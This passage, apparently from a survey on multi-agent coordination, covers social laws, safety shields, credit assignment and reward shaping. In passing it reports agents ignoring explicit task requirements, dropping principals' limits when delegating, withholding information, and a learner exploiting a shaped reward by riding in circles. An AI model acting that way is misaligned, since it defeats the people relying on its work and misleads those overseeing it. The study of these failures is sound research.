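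The second law is for robots that can sense their immediate neighbours. It lays a coarser network of one-way streets over the grid, gives priority at junctions to the robot that arrived first, and sets detailed rules for moving inside the blocks. If there are few robots for the size of the grid, a trip that would take t steps on an empty grid takes about t + 2n, plus terms that matter less as the grid grows. A trip of about n steps therefore takes roughly three times as long as it would on an empty grid. Each robot can still choose its own destinations and plan its own route.

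A stricter law makes the other agents more predictable but leaves each agent fewer ways to reach its goals. In *Minimal Social Laws*, Fitoussi and Tennenholtz (1998) look for laws that impose the fewest restrictions while still letting agents achieve their goals. Shoham and Tennenholtz proved that finding any useful law is NP-complete in general, although designers need to solve the problem only once for a given system.

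Fernandez, Probine and colleagues (2026), in *Social Laws for Multi-agent Coordination in Stochastic Environments*, quantify the trade-off for settings where actions have uncertain results. In their smallest example, two agents start at opposite corners of a two-by-two grid, and each earns 1 by reaching the other's corner. If they collide, both earn 0. Without a law, neither agent can guarantee itself more than 0, because the other might move into its path. If a law allows only clockwise moves, they never collide and each earns 1.

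For larger problems, Fernandez and colleagues first calculate E, the reward an agent could expect if the others did nothing. A system is *α-robust* if every agent still gets at least α × E when all agents carry out plans that assume the others do nothing. In a made-up example, a speed limit of 10 miles per hour might give a delivery vehicle an E of 40 and an α of 0.95, which guarantees it 38. A limit of 30 might raise E to 100 but lower α to 0.6, because the vehicles get in each other's way more often. The guarantee is then 60, so the looser law is better for that vehicle.

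### Agents that might not obey

These guarantees assume that every agent obeys. That is reasonable if one organisation builds them all, but Tennenholtz (1998) points out that agents from different designers may find some laws irrational to follow. *Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains* explains that an agent might do better by breaking a law that everyone else obeys. For example, a robot that never gives way at junctions gets everywhere sooner if all the others give way. But keeping right is an equilibrium, because a robot that drives on the left when everyone else keeps right will crash. *A Truthful Multiunit Profit-Optimal Mechanism for Synthesizing Social Laws* (2026) describes relaxing the assumption of obedience as an urgent problem, three decades after Shoham and Tennenholtz's work.

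One response is for the designer to state an explicit norm and sanction agents that break it. The sanction deters an agent that cares only about its expected reward if the chance of detection times the penalty exceeds the gain from breaking the rule. If jumping the queue for a lift saves a robot 5 minutes and cameras catch one offender in four, the penalty must delay the robot by more than 20 minutes. Such an agent will still break the rule when the gain is large enough, and a sanction has no effect on an agent that doesn't care about what it would lose.

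Designers can also choose rules that still work when some agents disobey them. Fernandez and colleagues describe an older measure, k-robustness, of how many agents can ignore a set of norms before the norms stop working. Traffic might keep moving on a wide road when several robots break the rules, but one robot going the wrong way on a single-lane bridge stops everyone.

### Shields for agents that learn

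An agent that learns by trial and error may find out that an action is dangerous only by taking it. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) proposes a *shield*, a separate program that blocks unsafe actions during and after learning. The designer writes the safety requirements in a formal language and supplies a rough model of how the environment responds to actions. An algorithm then works out which actions leave the agent able to stay safe from then on, whatever the environment does.

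The shield can sit before the learner and give it a list of safe actions to choose from, or sit after the learner and replace only the unsafe actions it chooses. In both positions, the shield should interfere as little as possible so the learner can still find the best safe policy.

A shield has to intervene while the agent can still avoid harm. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a car heading for a cliff, which must slow down long before it reaches the edge. Suppose a robot moves 3 positions per step and can reduce its speed by 1 each step. When it brakes, it moves 2 positions, then 1, and then stops. If only 2 positions remain before the edge, every available action leads over it, so the shield has to make the robot brake sooner. The shield's guarantee also depends on the accuracy of its model. If the designer assumed a dry floor and the robot needs twice the distance to stop on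 a wet one, the shield will approve unsafe actions.

With several agents, a single central shield has to check every combination of their actions. Six robots that can each move in four directions or stay put have 15,625 possible joint moves. *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2021) divides the work among several shields, each covering part of the map. Three robots in one part have only 125 joint moves. If some of the moves would be unsafe together, the shield replaces them with a safe default, such as staying put. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) adds a way to train shielded agents when the agents' dependencies on one another contain no loops.

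### When every agent obeys and nobody moves

Sensible rules can still fail when they make agents wait for one another in a loop. Suppose four robots reach a crossroads at the same moment, one from each side, and the rule is to give way to the robot on the right. Every robot has another on its right, so all four wait forever, even though none has broken the rule or hit anything.

Shoham and Tennenholtz warn that simple laws of this kind quickly lead to deadlocks. Their own law breaks ties in favour of robots travelling along columns, and their one-way streets bring robots to a junction from only two directions, so one robot can always move. A shield that makes robots stay put can also cause deadlock when two of them meet in a narrow corridor. Software agents got stuck in a similar way in some of the teams that Shekkizhar and colleagues studied, sending one another queries in a loop and never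 submitting any work.

A standstill becomes dangerous if the robots are carrying medicine or blocking a fire exit. Robots can also create a direct hazard together while each stays within its own limit. If each robot observes a weight limit of 100 kg and a bridge holds 250 kg, three robots crossing together can overload it. Preventing this requires a rule that no more than two may cross at once, which no robot can check by weighing itself. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) makes the general point that accidents can arise from interactions between controllers even when every component works as designed.

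### What the brief omits and delegation drops

Constraints protect only the parts of the principal's intent that someone has turned into constraints. The rest has to pass from the principal to the orchestrator and on to the agents, usually as text.

A brief can be incomplete without anyone noticing. Shekkizhar et al. gave agents a directory of colleagues they could contact, for jobs that no agent could finish alone. Agents' use of the directory depended mostly on whether their instructions named what a colleague held. An agent working on a competition-law case reported that an expert's report was "not provided", although a colleague it had never contacted had the report. The principal would probably have expected any competent assistant to ask around, so might not have thought to include that instruction.

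Context can also disappear when one agent delegates to another. In the same study, agents that passed on part of a job often dropped, narrowed or broadened the principal's limits, such as price ceilings and requirements for approval. Small losses add up. For example, if each limit has an independent 95% chance of surviving each hand-off, a single limit survives four hand-offs about 81% of the time, and a brief with ten limits survives one hand-off intact about 60% of the time.

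A spending limit built into the payment tool avoids this problem because it works whether or not anyone passes it on. *Maat* (2026) proposes a similar safeguard for information, using fixed programs that check each hand-off for missing fields and inconsistent names and can halt a run in trouble. These checks can detect a missing deadline only if someone decided beforehand that every brief needs one.

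### What the centre can't know

Even a perfect chain of delegation can only pass on the knowledge the centre has. The economist Friedrich Hayek based his case against central economic planning on this limit in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). Most of his argument also applies to a dispatcher.

1. Good allocation depends on the "particular circumstances of time and place", such as which machine is idle or which ship is sailing half empty.
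2. This knowledge is scattered among many people, and nobody has all of it.
3. The circumstances keep changing, so a plan based on yesterday's facts may be wrong today.
4. Much of the knowledge can't reach a central planner in a usable form, because statistics lump together things that differ in ways that matter for the decision.

Hayek concluded that the people on the spot should decide. They also need to take account of the rest of the economy, and he argued that prices let them do so. If a source of tin disappears, the price rises and users economise, though most of them never learn what happened.

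The first three premises fit a robot fleet well. Shoham and Tennenholtz thought that a central controller with full information was a reasonable assumption in some applications but untenable in general. The fourth premise is weaker for machines than for people. A robot can report its position and battery level every second, and a software agent can forward every document it has read. Bids also help, as in Smith's Contract Net. When B bids 30 minutes for parcel Y, that figure already includes the extra time it needs because of the ramp, so the dispatcher can assign the parcels well without a map that shows the ramp.

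But bids and reports convey only some of the local knowledge. A dispatcher that asks only how many minutes a job will take won't learn that the parcel is leaking. Separate bids for each parcel also leave out how the jobs combine, and a robot would need 1,023 bids to cover every combination of ten parcels. With language models, sending the information is easy, but the orchestrator can take in only a limited amount. If it reads everything its subagents have read, it loses much of the benefit of delegating and may fill its context window. The sensible reading of Hayek is that some decisions should stay with the agents that have the facts, and the case for this strengthens as the facts change faster or become harder to summarise.

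### Dependence on one controller

Central control also makes the whole team depend on one party. If a dispatcher is down 1% of the time, the fleet loses 1% of its working time on average, the same as if each robot independently broke down 1% of the time. But the dispatcher's failures stop every robot at once. Similarly, an orchestrator that misreads "board members" as "executives" passes the misreading to every subagent. Their results will then agree with one another, which makes the mistake harder to spot.

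Shekkizhar and colleagues found that replacing the lead agent changed a team's scores significantly, while replacing the specialists under the same lead produced about as many wins as losses. This result probably exaggerates the lead's importance, because scores were based on the final document, which the lead wrote, and favoured longer documents. Constraints that work without the orchestrator somewhat reduce the team's dependence on it. For example, robots that keep right won't collide head-on while the dispatcher is down, though they won't receive new tasks.

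### Counting the failures

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) classified and counted the failures of language-model teams. Six expert annotators studied the records, or traces, of seven multi-agent frameworks on more than 200 tasks. They based their categories on these traces and refined the definitions until they agreed closely (a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). A language model then used the resulting 14 failure modes, known as MAST, to label 1,642 traces.

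| Category | Failure mode | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| System design (about 44%) | Repeating steps | 15.7% |
| | Not recognising when to stop | 12.4% |
| | Disobeying the task specification | 11.8% |
| | Losing conversation history | 2.8% |
| | Disobeying the role specification | 1.5% |
| Misalignment between agents (about 32%) | Acting differently from one's own reasoning | 13.2% |
| | Drifting off the task | 7.4% |
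| | Failing to ask for clarification | 6.8% |
| | Restarting the conversation | 2.2% |
| | Ignoring another agent's input | 1.9% |
| | Withholding information | 0.85% |
| Verification (about 24%) | Checking incorrectly | 9.1% |
| | Checking partly or not at all | 8.2% |
| | Ending too early | 6.2% |

The percentages are shares of all the failures found, so they don't show how often teams fail. An earlier version of the study gave different figures for the three categories (41.77%, 36.94% and 21.30%), and *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* still quotes those.

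Failures in which information visibly goes missing, through lost history, ignored input or withheld information, make up less than 6% of the total. Disobeying the task specification is twice as common as all three together. For example, a user asked a team of agents for a version of the word game Wordle with a new word every day, and the team wrote one with a fixed list of words. It did so again when the user explicitly ruled out a fixed list. Some cases of disobedience may still involve lost context, since a requirement that disappears between two agents can look like disobedience in the final product.

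The study used models from the generation of GPT-4 and Claude 3.7, so its exact shares are out of date. *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail Using IT-Bench and MAST* (Sebin, Jha and colleagues, 2026) applied the same list of failure modes to 310 traces of newer models diagnosing computer outages. Failed runs averaged 2.6 different failure modes with Gemini 3 Flash, the strongest of the three models tested, and 5.3 with GPT-OSS-120B, the weakest. Repeating steps, the most common failure in the original study, occurred in over 90% of one model's *successful* runs. Checking a system again is often right during an outage, so a frequent mode isn't necessarily a harmful one. Incorrect checking was a worse sign, occurring 52% more often in Gemini's failed runs than in its successful ones. Each trace came from a single agent working with tools, which suggests that many of the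 "multi-agent" failures can occur with only one agent.

*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that debate a question over several rounds, and classifies failures using 3,211 failed debates. In a sample of successful debates, 91.2% contained at least one error, so errors alone didn't separate success from failure. The larger difference was in whether the agents recovered, as a wrong framing of the problem persisted in 60% of failed debates and 8% of successful ones. In these debates, access to evidence mattered much more than hierarchy or explicit roles. Letting the agents look up evidence cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4% on two sets of questions that require combining several facts. Adding a hierarchy made the agents switch back and forth between answers less often but didn't reduce failures overall, and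 giving them explicit roles had no detectable effect.

Verification remains a weakness in newer models. Shekkizhar and colleagues examined more than 2,500 runs with models including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and found no case in which an agent checked another agent's factual claim against a source. Agents sometimes redid a calculation, but otherwise they checked claims only when the rules of the interaction forced them to. Unlike the agents Cemri and colleagues studied, these agents worked for different principals. Shekkizhar and colleagues' results show which failures occur, but not how often.

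These findings favour building checks into the system over asking agents to be careful. Sebin and colleagues report that prompt changes improved performance by at most about 15.6% in earlier experiments, while structural changes, such as a fixed procedure that decides when a run may end, brought gains of up to 53%. These figures are the best results from separate tests, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

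## How can useful group behaviour come from local rewards?

An agent may know things about its situation that a central planner doesn't, but it still needs a way to tell which choices serve the principal. A designer can provide this through the agent's own, or local, reward. Rewarding agents for their own results can make them work against one another. Rewarding them all for the team's result avoids that, but in a large team an agent can tell little from the shared score about whether it chose well. Wolpert and Tumer developed a third option, the difference reward, which substantially reduces both problems.

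### Three rewards for two robots

Suppose the designer gives 50 points to whichever robot reaches a parcel first and deducts one point for each minute a robot takes. A is faster to both parcels, so it earns 40 from X or 38 from Y whatever B does, and it learns to take X. B then earns 20 by going to Y and would lose 11 by following A to X, so the robots settle on this pairing, and G is 60. The best pairing sends A to Y and B to X, which raises G to 77, but A would earn 2 points less.

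These rewards add up to G in all four cases. The problem is that A's reward doesn't include the effect of A's choice on B.

One remedy is to reward both robots with G itself. The other is to use the difference reward, which is the actual G minus what G would be without this agent's action. If B fetched X while A stayed at the depot, G would be 39. So when B goes to X, A receives 77 − 39 = 38 for going to Y and 29 − 39 = −10 for going to X. When B goes to Y, G without A would be 20, so A receives 40 for going to X and −12 for going to Y.

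| A goes for | B goes for | G | Own result (A, B) | Difference reward (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | Y | 60 | 40, 20 | 40, 20 |
| Y | X | 77 | 38, 39 | 38, 39 |
| X | X | 29 | 40, −11 | −10, −11 |
| Y | Y | 8 | 38, −30 | −12, −30 |

The last two columns differ only in A's reward when both robots go for the same parcel. If A is paid by its own result, it earns 40 for reaching X first, although B would have delivered the parcel a minute later. Under the difference reward, A gets nothing for that parcel and still bears the cost of the trip.

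A now has a reason to take Y when B is on X, and B has a reason to stay there, since it would get −30 on Y instead of 39. The pairing that scores 77 is therefore an equilibrium. Unfortunately, so is the one that scores 60. Switching alone from there would cut A's reward from 40 to −12, or B's from 20 to −11, so both would have to switch at once. The outcome can depend on which robot moves first. If both start on X, they end at 77 if A changes first and at 60 if B does.

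Rewarding both robots with G would leave the same two equilibria, because subtracting a number that A can't influence doesn't change the ranking of A's options. Good incentives therefore don't determine which equilibrium the team reaches, whereas a dispatcher could order the robots into the better one.

### Two tests for a local reward

Wolpert and Tumer look for two properties in a local reward. A system is *factored* if, whenever one agent changes its behaviour and the others keep theirs, that agent's reward rises exactly when G rises. In symbols, with g_i for agent i's reward, a_i for its action and a_−i for everyone else's actions,

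g_i(a_i, a_−i) ≥ g_i(a′_i, a_−i) if and only if G(a_i, a_−i) ≥ G(a′_i, a_−i).

*Learnability* measures how well an agent can detect its own effect on its reward, g_i. It is the size of the change in g_i when agent i varies its behaviour, divided by the size of the change when all the other agents vary theirs. If the ratio is low, a good choice can still be followed by a poor reward because of something another agent did.

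Rewarding each agent for its own result fails the first test. When B is on X, if A switches from X to Y, G rises from 29 to 77 but A's reward falls from 40 to 38. The reward is still perfectly learnable for A, because B's choice doesn't affect it.

The team reward is always factored, because each agent's reward is G. It works less well in larger teams. Suppose 49 other pairs of robots face the same choice elsewhere in the city, and all of them are still choosing at random. Their combined score varies with a standard deviation of about 187, while A's choice changes G by only about 50, so the team's score could fall even when A makes the right choice. In A's difference reward, the other pairs' scores appear in both terms and cancel out. With only two robots, the subtraction barely helps, because the right choice for A depends on B.

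*Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates* explains that any reward made of G minus something the agent can't affect is factored, so the designer can subtract whichever such quantity removes the most noise. One variant subtracts the average of G over the actions the agent might have taken. This reward is more learnable than one that subtracts G computed without the agent, but it is harder to compute. According to *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*, however, a factored system can't in general also free every agent's reward from all outside influence.

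A designer can easily violate the "can't affect" condition by accident. Suppose A blocks a corridor and delays B by 5 minutes. If the designer deletes A's trip from the record but keeps B's delayed time, the 5 minutes appear in both terms and cancel, so the delay doesn't lower A's reward. The guarantee holds only if the designer also resets everything that A's action influenced.

### A crowded bar

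*Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems* reports an early test on a version of economist Brian Arthur's El Farol bar problem. Every week, 168 simulated agents each choose one of seven nights to visit a bar. A night with y visitors is worth y × e^(−y/6) to the group. This value peaks at 2.21 with six visitors, so there are four times as many agents as the bar can comfortably hold over the week. Each agent keeps a running estimate of the reward from each night and favours the better nights, experimenting less over time.

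The experiment compared three rewards: an equal share of the night's value, the value of the whole week, and the difference reward. These were the results of a typical run after 2,000 weeks.

| Reward | Value of the week | What the agents did |
|---|---|---|
| Equal share of own night | 3.25 | Spread evenly over the seven nights |
| Team result | 6.01 | Reached neither the best pattern nor the worst |
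| Difference reward | 13.05 | Six agents on each of six nights, 132 on the other |

The group does best by sacrificing one night to keep the others quiet. Rewarding each agent with an equal share of its night's value undoes this arrangement. An agent on the packed night gets almost nothing and could get 0.31 by becoming the seventh visitor on a quiet one. That first move lowers the group's total by only 0.03, but other agents have the same incentive, and they keep moving until about 24 attend every night. Each night is then worth 0.44, whereas each quiet night was worth 2.21. Under the difference reward, the seventh visitor would earn −0.03, so it has no reason to leave the packed night.

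Averaged over 50 runs, the team reward also reached the best value eventually, but it took 6,500 weeks, more than 30 times as long as the difference reward. When only one night counted towards G, it took 1,250 weeks, five times as long as the difference reward. The team reward worked well with few agents and got worse as the number grew, while the difference reward was little affected. This fits the theory, since the team reward points agents in the right direction but makes each agent's effect hard to distinguish from everyone else's.

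The difference reward also needed less communication than the team reward. Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer point out in *General Principles of Learning-Based Multi-Agent Systems* that an agent can calculate its difference reward from the attendance on its own night, whereas the team reward requires someone to collect the figures for all seven nights. But the designer had to write an exact formula for the value of a week and derive each agent's reward from it.

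### Credit when there is no formula

Removing one visitor from the bar calculation takes a single subtraction, but in a team of language models, removing one message could change everything the other agents write afterwards, and no formula gives the result. The problem matters more as runs get longer. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* notes that runs of Moonshot's Kimi agents can reach 1,500 coordinated steps, so a single final score gives little information about any one step. A shared score also rewards an agent that contributed nothing. Working out who contributed what is called credit assignment, and researchers have adapted the difference reward to it in several ways.

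COMA, which Jakob Foerster and colleagues presented in 2018, predicts the missing outcomes. During training, a central program called a critic learns to estimate the value of any combination of actions. Each agent's credit is the estimated value of what the team did, minus the average estimate across the actions that agent could have taken while the others kept theirs. If B is on X and A is equally likely to choose either parcel, the average is (29 + 77) / 2 = 53, so A gets a credit of 24 for Y and −24 for X. This works when an agent has few possible actions. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) observe in *The Trace Is the State* that a language model's action is a whole message, so a program can only sample the alternatives, not list them all.

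*Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) applies the difference reward almost directly. A "Thinker" writes out reasoning about a mathematics problem and a "Solver" gives the answer. The Thinker's credit is the pair's score minus the Solver's score when it answers without the Thinker. That credit is zero if the Solver would have been right anyway, and negative if the reasoning turned a right answer into a wrong one. The Solver needs a different signal, because removing it would leave no answer to score.

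Compared with a shared reward, this raised accuracy on the 500-problem MATH500 set by 1.0 to 2.2 percentage points for all four models tested. Other results were mixed. On a small competition set, one model improved from 20% to 35% and another fell from 57.5% to 45%. With a different training algorithm, one model did worse on MATH500 too, scoring 84.4% against 87.0% with the shared reward. The extra solo answers also required more computing, which the comparison didn't control for. The benefit therefore looks real but small in this setting, and it isn't dependable.

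The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, gives each agent a share of the joint result equal to the average amount it adds when agents join one at a time, taken over every possible order. When both robots go for X, A adds 40 if it joins first and −10 if it joins second, so its Shapley value is 15. B's is 14, and the two add up to G, which is 29, as Shapley values always do. Difference rewards don't necessarily add up to G, and here they total −21.

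Shapley values split G exactly, but they can fail the factoredness test that difference rewards pass. In a two-robot team, half of A's Shapley value depends on how A would do alone. If a change in A's behaviour raised G by 5 but lowered A's solo result by 10, A's Shapley value would drop by 2.5. Shapley values also take a lot of computation, since ten agents form 1,024 possible groups.

*Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) trains a planner and its workers with what it calls Shapley-based credit. To save computation, it scores each run with and without one worker, which makes the credit a difference reward. The planner gets the average of its workers' credits, with harmful workers counted as zero, so hiring a harmful worker lowers the planner's credit no more than hiring a useless one. Across four sets of research questions, the method averaged 32.56, against 30.81 for the best system trained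 on a shared reward. The share of harmful workers fell from 5.48% to 4.40%. But the method also gives a bonus for valid tool calls, so better credit assignment may account for only some of the gain.

Chen and colleagues' method, C3, assigns credit to an agent's message by comparing it with alternatives. It returns to a point in a recorded run, substitutes another message that the same agent might have written, and lets the rest of the team finish from there. Suppose the message is a plan, and the team gets the right answer in three of four continuations from one plan and in one of four from another. The first plan's credit is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5, and the second's is −0.5.

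Chen and colleagues argue that deleting an agent measures the value of having that agent present at all. Deletion also gives later agents an input they would never normally see. This shifts the credit for all alternatives at the same point in a run equally, so their order doesn't change, but it can distort comparisons between agents.

C3 ranked alternative messages far more accurately than a learned critic. Its rankings had a correlation of 0.69 with a more thorough reference test, compared with 0.29 for the critic. Two such reference tests had a correlation of only 0.73 with each other. The researchers then trained a two-agent team in which one agent plans and the other solves.

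| Source of credit | MATH500 | GSM8K (school mathematics) |
|---|---|---|
| Learned critic | 69.3% | 92.9% |
| One score for the whole run | 74.5% | 93.4% |
| C3 | 82.8% | 93.4% |

These figures come from a test that limited the length of the agents' answers. C3's lead was smaller when answers could be four times as long. With that longer limit, C3 improved the starting model by 2.26 points over four benchmarks, and the critic improved it by 1.17. C3 also used 37% fewer training tokens than the critic, because it regenerates only what comes after the substituted message.

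The counterfactual's reliability depends heavily on the team. Chen and colleagues split the continuations in half and checked whether both halves ranked the first agent's messages the same way. The agreement was 0.64 in a chain of two agents, 0.16 in a chain of three and 0.01 in a chain of ten. Sampling noise grew somewhat, but the main cause was that the first agent in the long chain hardly influenced the final answer, so its messages differed little in value. Running the counterfactual therefore doesn't remove the learnability problem.

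C3 also works only if the record contains everything that affects what happens next. Restoring the text won't undo an email the agent has sent or a change it has made to a live database. All of these methods were tested on fairly small models, mostly with questions that have checkable answers, so their value for the strongest models on long, open-ended work is unproven.

### Local rules without rewards

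Agents can also divide work without learning from any reward. In many robot swarms, each robot follows a *response-threshold* rule, which makes it more likely to take up a task as the need for that task grows. A standard version, borrowed from models of ant colonies, sets the probability at s² / (s² + θ²), where s is the strength of the need and θ is the robot's threshold.

Suppose s is the number of parcels waiting. With five parcels, a robot whose threshold is 5 has a 50% chance of starting work at each step, while one whose threshold is 20 has about a 6% chance. If the first robot breaks down and the pile grows to 20, the second robot's chance rises to 50%. It acts as a reserve, though nobody has assigned it that role or told it about the breakdown.

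The designer still has to choose what the robots sense and set their thresholds. Jang and colleagues describe systems that adjust the thresholds based on how long a robot has spent on a task, its record of success, or messages from a central unit. They add that predicting the result eventually requires a model of the whole swarm.

Paine, Bizyaeva and Benjamin (2025), in *Census-Based Population Autonomy For Distributed Robotic Teaming*, summarise the usual trade-off, in which simple local rules scale well and tolerate failures but often can't handle complex combinatorial problems. The two parcels are a small example, because a robot that reacts only to the number of parcels waiting can't discover that A should take the parcel that is slower for it.

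### Sixteen agents and a compiler

Language-model agents can follow much richer rules, because they can read a description of the work and judge what needs doing. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (February 2026) describes how 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 were set to write a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a processor can run. The team had no orchestrator. An agent claimed a task by adding a text file naming the task to a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, the version-control software rejected the later claim and that agent had to pick another. Agents mostly chose what seemed the most obvious next problem.

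After two weeks and just under $20,000 of computing, the agents had written a 100,000-line compiler that could build the Linux kernel for three types of processor. It still relied on GCC, an established compiler, for one stage of starting Linux on x86 machines, and the programs it produced ran more slowly than those GCC produced with all its optimisations turned off. Willison (2026), in *The Claude C Compiler*, reports that Chris Lattner, who created the LLVM compiler system, reviewed the code and was generally impressed.

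Carlini let the agents choose their everyday tasks and put most of his effort into their surroundings, especially the tests. An agent that picks its own work will solve whatever problem the tests define, so the tests had to be nearly perfect. When new features began to break old ones, he added automatic checks that stopped agents from submitting such changes. He also gave some agents standing jobs, such as merging duplicate code or maintaining the documentation, which is a modest form of top-down assignment.

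Carlini's most important intervention came when the agents reached the Linux kernel. Until then, they could each work on a different failing test. The kernel was one large task, so all 16 hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's fixes. The claim files didn't help, because there were no separate tasks to claim. Carlini then compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random selection with the new compiler. This gave each agent different files to test and different bugs to find, so the agents could divide the work among themselves again.

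### What a shared workspace has to contain

*Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Shared Context* (Mao, Gu and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence about which rules matter, because the rules were removed one at a time. In the paper's system, DeLM, agents claim tasks from a queue and post findings to a shared log. The first agent to claim a task gets it, and each agent can hold only one unfinished task at a time. Log entries are permanent, so an agent that finds a mistake posts a new entry describing the conditions under which it occurs. Every agent can see who is working on what.

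In one run, two agents began adjusting the same dimensions of an optical device. One saw the other's claim, stopped its own search and returned to a different part of the design, without needing an orchestrator to notice the overlap.

On ten long programming tasks, two DeLM agents running GPT-6-Astra finished 1.54 times as fast as a single agent, and two running Claude Opus 5.5 finished 2.02 times as fast. Any one of three changes cut the speed to between 0.82 and 1.09 times that of a single agent: hiding the agents' status from one another, delaying findings until a task was complete, or replacing the log with direct messages. Hiding status slowed the agents most, because they duplicated work and found out too late. Accuracy fell by at most 3.3 points, so on these tasks the rules for sharing information affected speed much more than accuracy.

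The agents choose their own tasks, but Mao and colleagues wrote the queue's rules and detailed instructions on when to read and post. They also made whichever agent starts first responsible for reserving part of the work for itself and listing complementary tasks for the others. The system therefore begins with a little central planning, although any agent can add tasks later.

Sharing more work also spreads mistakes. Increasing the number of agents from two to four made the system faster on the same tasks but cut accuracy by 3 to 4 points, because each agent built less of its own solution and a fault in one shared component could end up in several solutions.

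Reading the shared record becomes harder in much larger teams. *AgentCue* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) discusses Agensh, a system in which up to 1,024 agents rebuilt a document-conversion program without an orchestrator. Its test pass rate rose by 17.05% between 1 and 128 agents but by only 4.12% between 128 and 1,024. At the largest size, a direct read of the shared log returned only the latest 2,000 entries, and agents had to search for older ones.

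AgentCue condenses that record. After every 32 work sessions, it counts which agents have used or reviewed one another's results and which types of task each has done. It then fits a statistical model to these counts and publishes a summary that agents can use to choose tasks and partners. The researchers define the task types in advance. In their tests, the summaries improved both efficiency and accuracy. However, the counts include incorrect work as well as correct work, so they show how active each agent has been on each type of task but not how much it contributed.

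## What goes wrong when local rewards are shaped?

Even a local reward that favours the right choices may come too rarely for an agent to learn from it. Suppose a robot earns points only when it delivers a parcel, and the route requires 20 correct turns. If it turns left or right at random, about one trip in a million succeeds. Designers often respond to such sparse feedback with reward shaping, which means adding extra reward for progress along the way. The agent then gets feedback sooner, but it learns to collect the extra reward, and there may be easier ways to do that than delivering parcels.

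### The bicycle that went in circles

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained a program to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal. At first they rewarded it for moving towards the goal but didn't penalise it for moving away. The program learned to ride in circles near its starting point, because on each lap it earned a reward on the way towards the goal and lost nothing on the way back.

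Suppose the goal is 50 metres away, and the program riding the bicycle gets 100 points for arriving and 1 point for each metre of progress, but loses nothing for moving away. Riding straight there earns 150 points. A loop that goes 30 metres closer and 30 metres back earns 30 points, so six laps earn 180. The program can keep adding laps, so circling is the best policy under this reward.

### Bonuses that cancel

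Subtracting a point for every metre in the wrong direction would make each lap worth zero. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this fix into a general rule. The designer gives each state s a number, Φ(s), called its potential, which is usually higher for states closer to success. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives the extra reward

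F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Here γ is the agent's discount factor, the number it multiplies a reward by for each step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a point that arrives one step later counts as 0.9 points now.

Consider a loop of three states, Far, Middle and Near, with potentials of 0, 5 and 10.

| Move | Bonus for progress only | F with γ = 1 | F with γ = 0.9 | The same, valued at the start of the lap |
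|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far to Middle | 5 | 5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Middle to Near | 5 | 5 | 4 | 3.6 |
| Near to Far | 0 | −10 | −10 | −8.1 |
| Whole lap | 10 | 0 | | 0 |

The agent gains nothing by circling because the last move subtracts everything the first two added. On any route, each state's potential is added when the agent arrives and subtracted when it leaves, so after T steps only the potentials of the first and last states remain, and the bonuses add up to γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0). The agent can't change its starting state, so if the first term is zero or approaches zero as T grows, the bonuses change the value of every policy by the same amount and the best policy remains the best.

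This guarantee depends on three details that are easy to get wrong. The bonus must use the agent's discount factor, γ. If a designer leaves γ out of the formula and the agent discounts at 0.9, a lap is worth 5 + 4.5 − 8.1 = 1.4 points, and circling forever is worth about 5.2. The potential at the end of a run must also be zero. Otherwise, an agent that is in Near when time runs out keeps 10 points that it should have lost. The potential must also depend only on the state, so the guarantee doesn't cover a fixed bonus for taking a particular action.

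Ng and colleagues also proved that any bonus without this form makes a worse policy look best in some environment. Such a bonus can still be harmless in a particular environment, but the designer has to know enough about that environment to be sure. The paper traces several well-known shaping "bugs" to bonuses of the wrong form, and shows how to build potentials from the distance to a goal or from a list of subgoals.

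Many learning programs keep a table of estimates, called Q-values, of how good each action is in each state. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that adding potential-based bonuses has the same effect on learning as starting with the potentials already in the table. A potential is therefore a first guess, which experience can correct. For an agent that learns alone and explores enough, a bad guess slows learning but doesn't change the final policy.

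### Several learners can settle somewhere else

With several agents, a bad first guess can have a permanent effect. *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems* (Devlin and Kudenko, 2011) proved that potential-based bonuses leave the set of equilibria unchanged, however many agents receive them. If every agent but one keeps its policy fixed, the bonuses change the remaining agent's total reward by the same amount whatever it does, so its best response stays the same. Since this is true of each agent, a combination of policies is an equilibrium with the bonuses exactly when it is one without them.

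But the theorem doesn't determine which equilibrium the agents will reach. Bonuses change what one agent tries early on, which changes what the others experience and learn.

Devlin and Kudenko demonstrated this with a small two-agent game. The first agent chooses between a safe route, which gives a reward of 9, and a risky one. On the risky route, both agents pick action *a* or *b*. They gain 10 if they match and lose 10 if they don't. Taking the safe route is an equilibrium, and so is matching on the risky one. A mismatch isn't, because the first agent could do better by taking the safe route.

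The experiment compared four groups of agents. The first received no bonuses. The second had a good potential, which was highest in the state agents reach by matching, and the third had a bad potential, which was highest in the state they reach by failing to match. The fourth received fixed bonuses for entering certain states, including 30 points for the failed match. The table shows the bonuses on each route, with a potential of zero at the end of a round.

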